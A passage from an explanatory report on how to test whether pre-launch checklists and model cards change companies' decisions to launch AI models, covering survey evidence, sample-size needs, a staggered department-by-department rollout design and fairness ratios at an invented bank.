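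These were survey answers, and a manager with a sales target may act differently. But the result fits the accounts of lenders who tested for fairness because they expected an examination. It also suggests that regulation may prevent some systems from being proposed, and a count of blocked launches would not include those systems.

### What a trial of real launches would need

None of these trials measured whether a company changed, delayed or stopped a launch. The researchers who added model cards to 42 models measured downloads, not launch decisions. Deng and colleagues call on researchers to put such tools into companies' everyday work and evaluate them there.

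One obstacle to testing a checklist is the number of launches required. Suppose a company significantly changes 10% of its models just before launch, and a new checklist would raise that to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need about 200 launches with the checklist and 200 without. That would take ten years at a company with 40 launches a year, and one year at a financial firm with 400.

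The company's lawyers might also object to a trial that leaves half of its models unchecked. The company could instead introduce the checklist in one department at a time, in random order, until every department has it, and compare departments that have it with those still waiting. This design would probably need more launches, because models from the same department tend to resemble each other, and staff who change departments could take the checklist with them.

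If the checklist works well, teams will fix their models before the final review, and the number of refusals may fall. The invented bank should therefore record its ratio at the first test and again at launch, along with any change to the launch date and any project it abandons. A rise from 0.75 to 0.84 between the two tests would count as a success even if nobody refused a model, as long as models without the checklist improved less.
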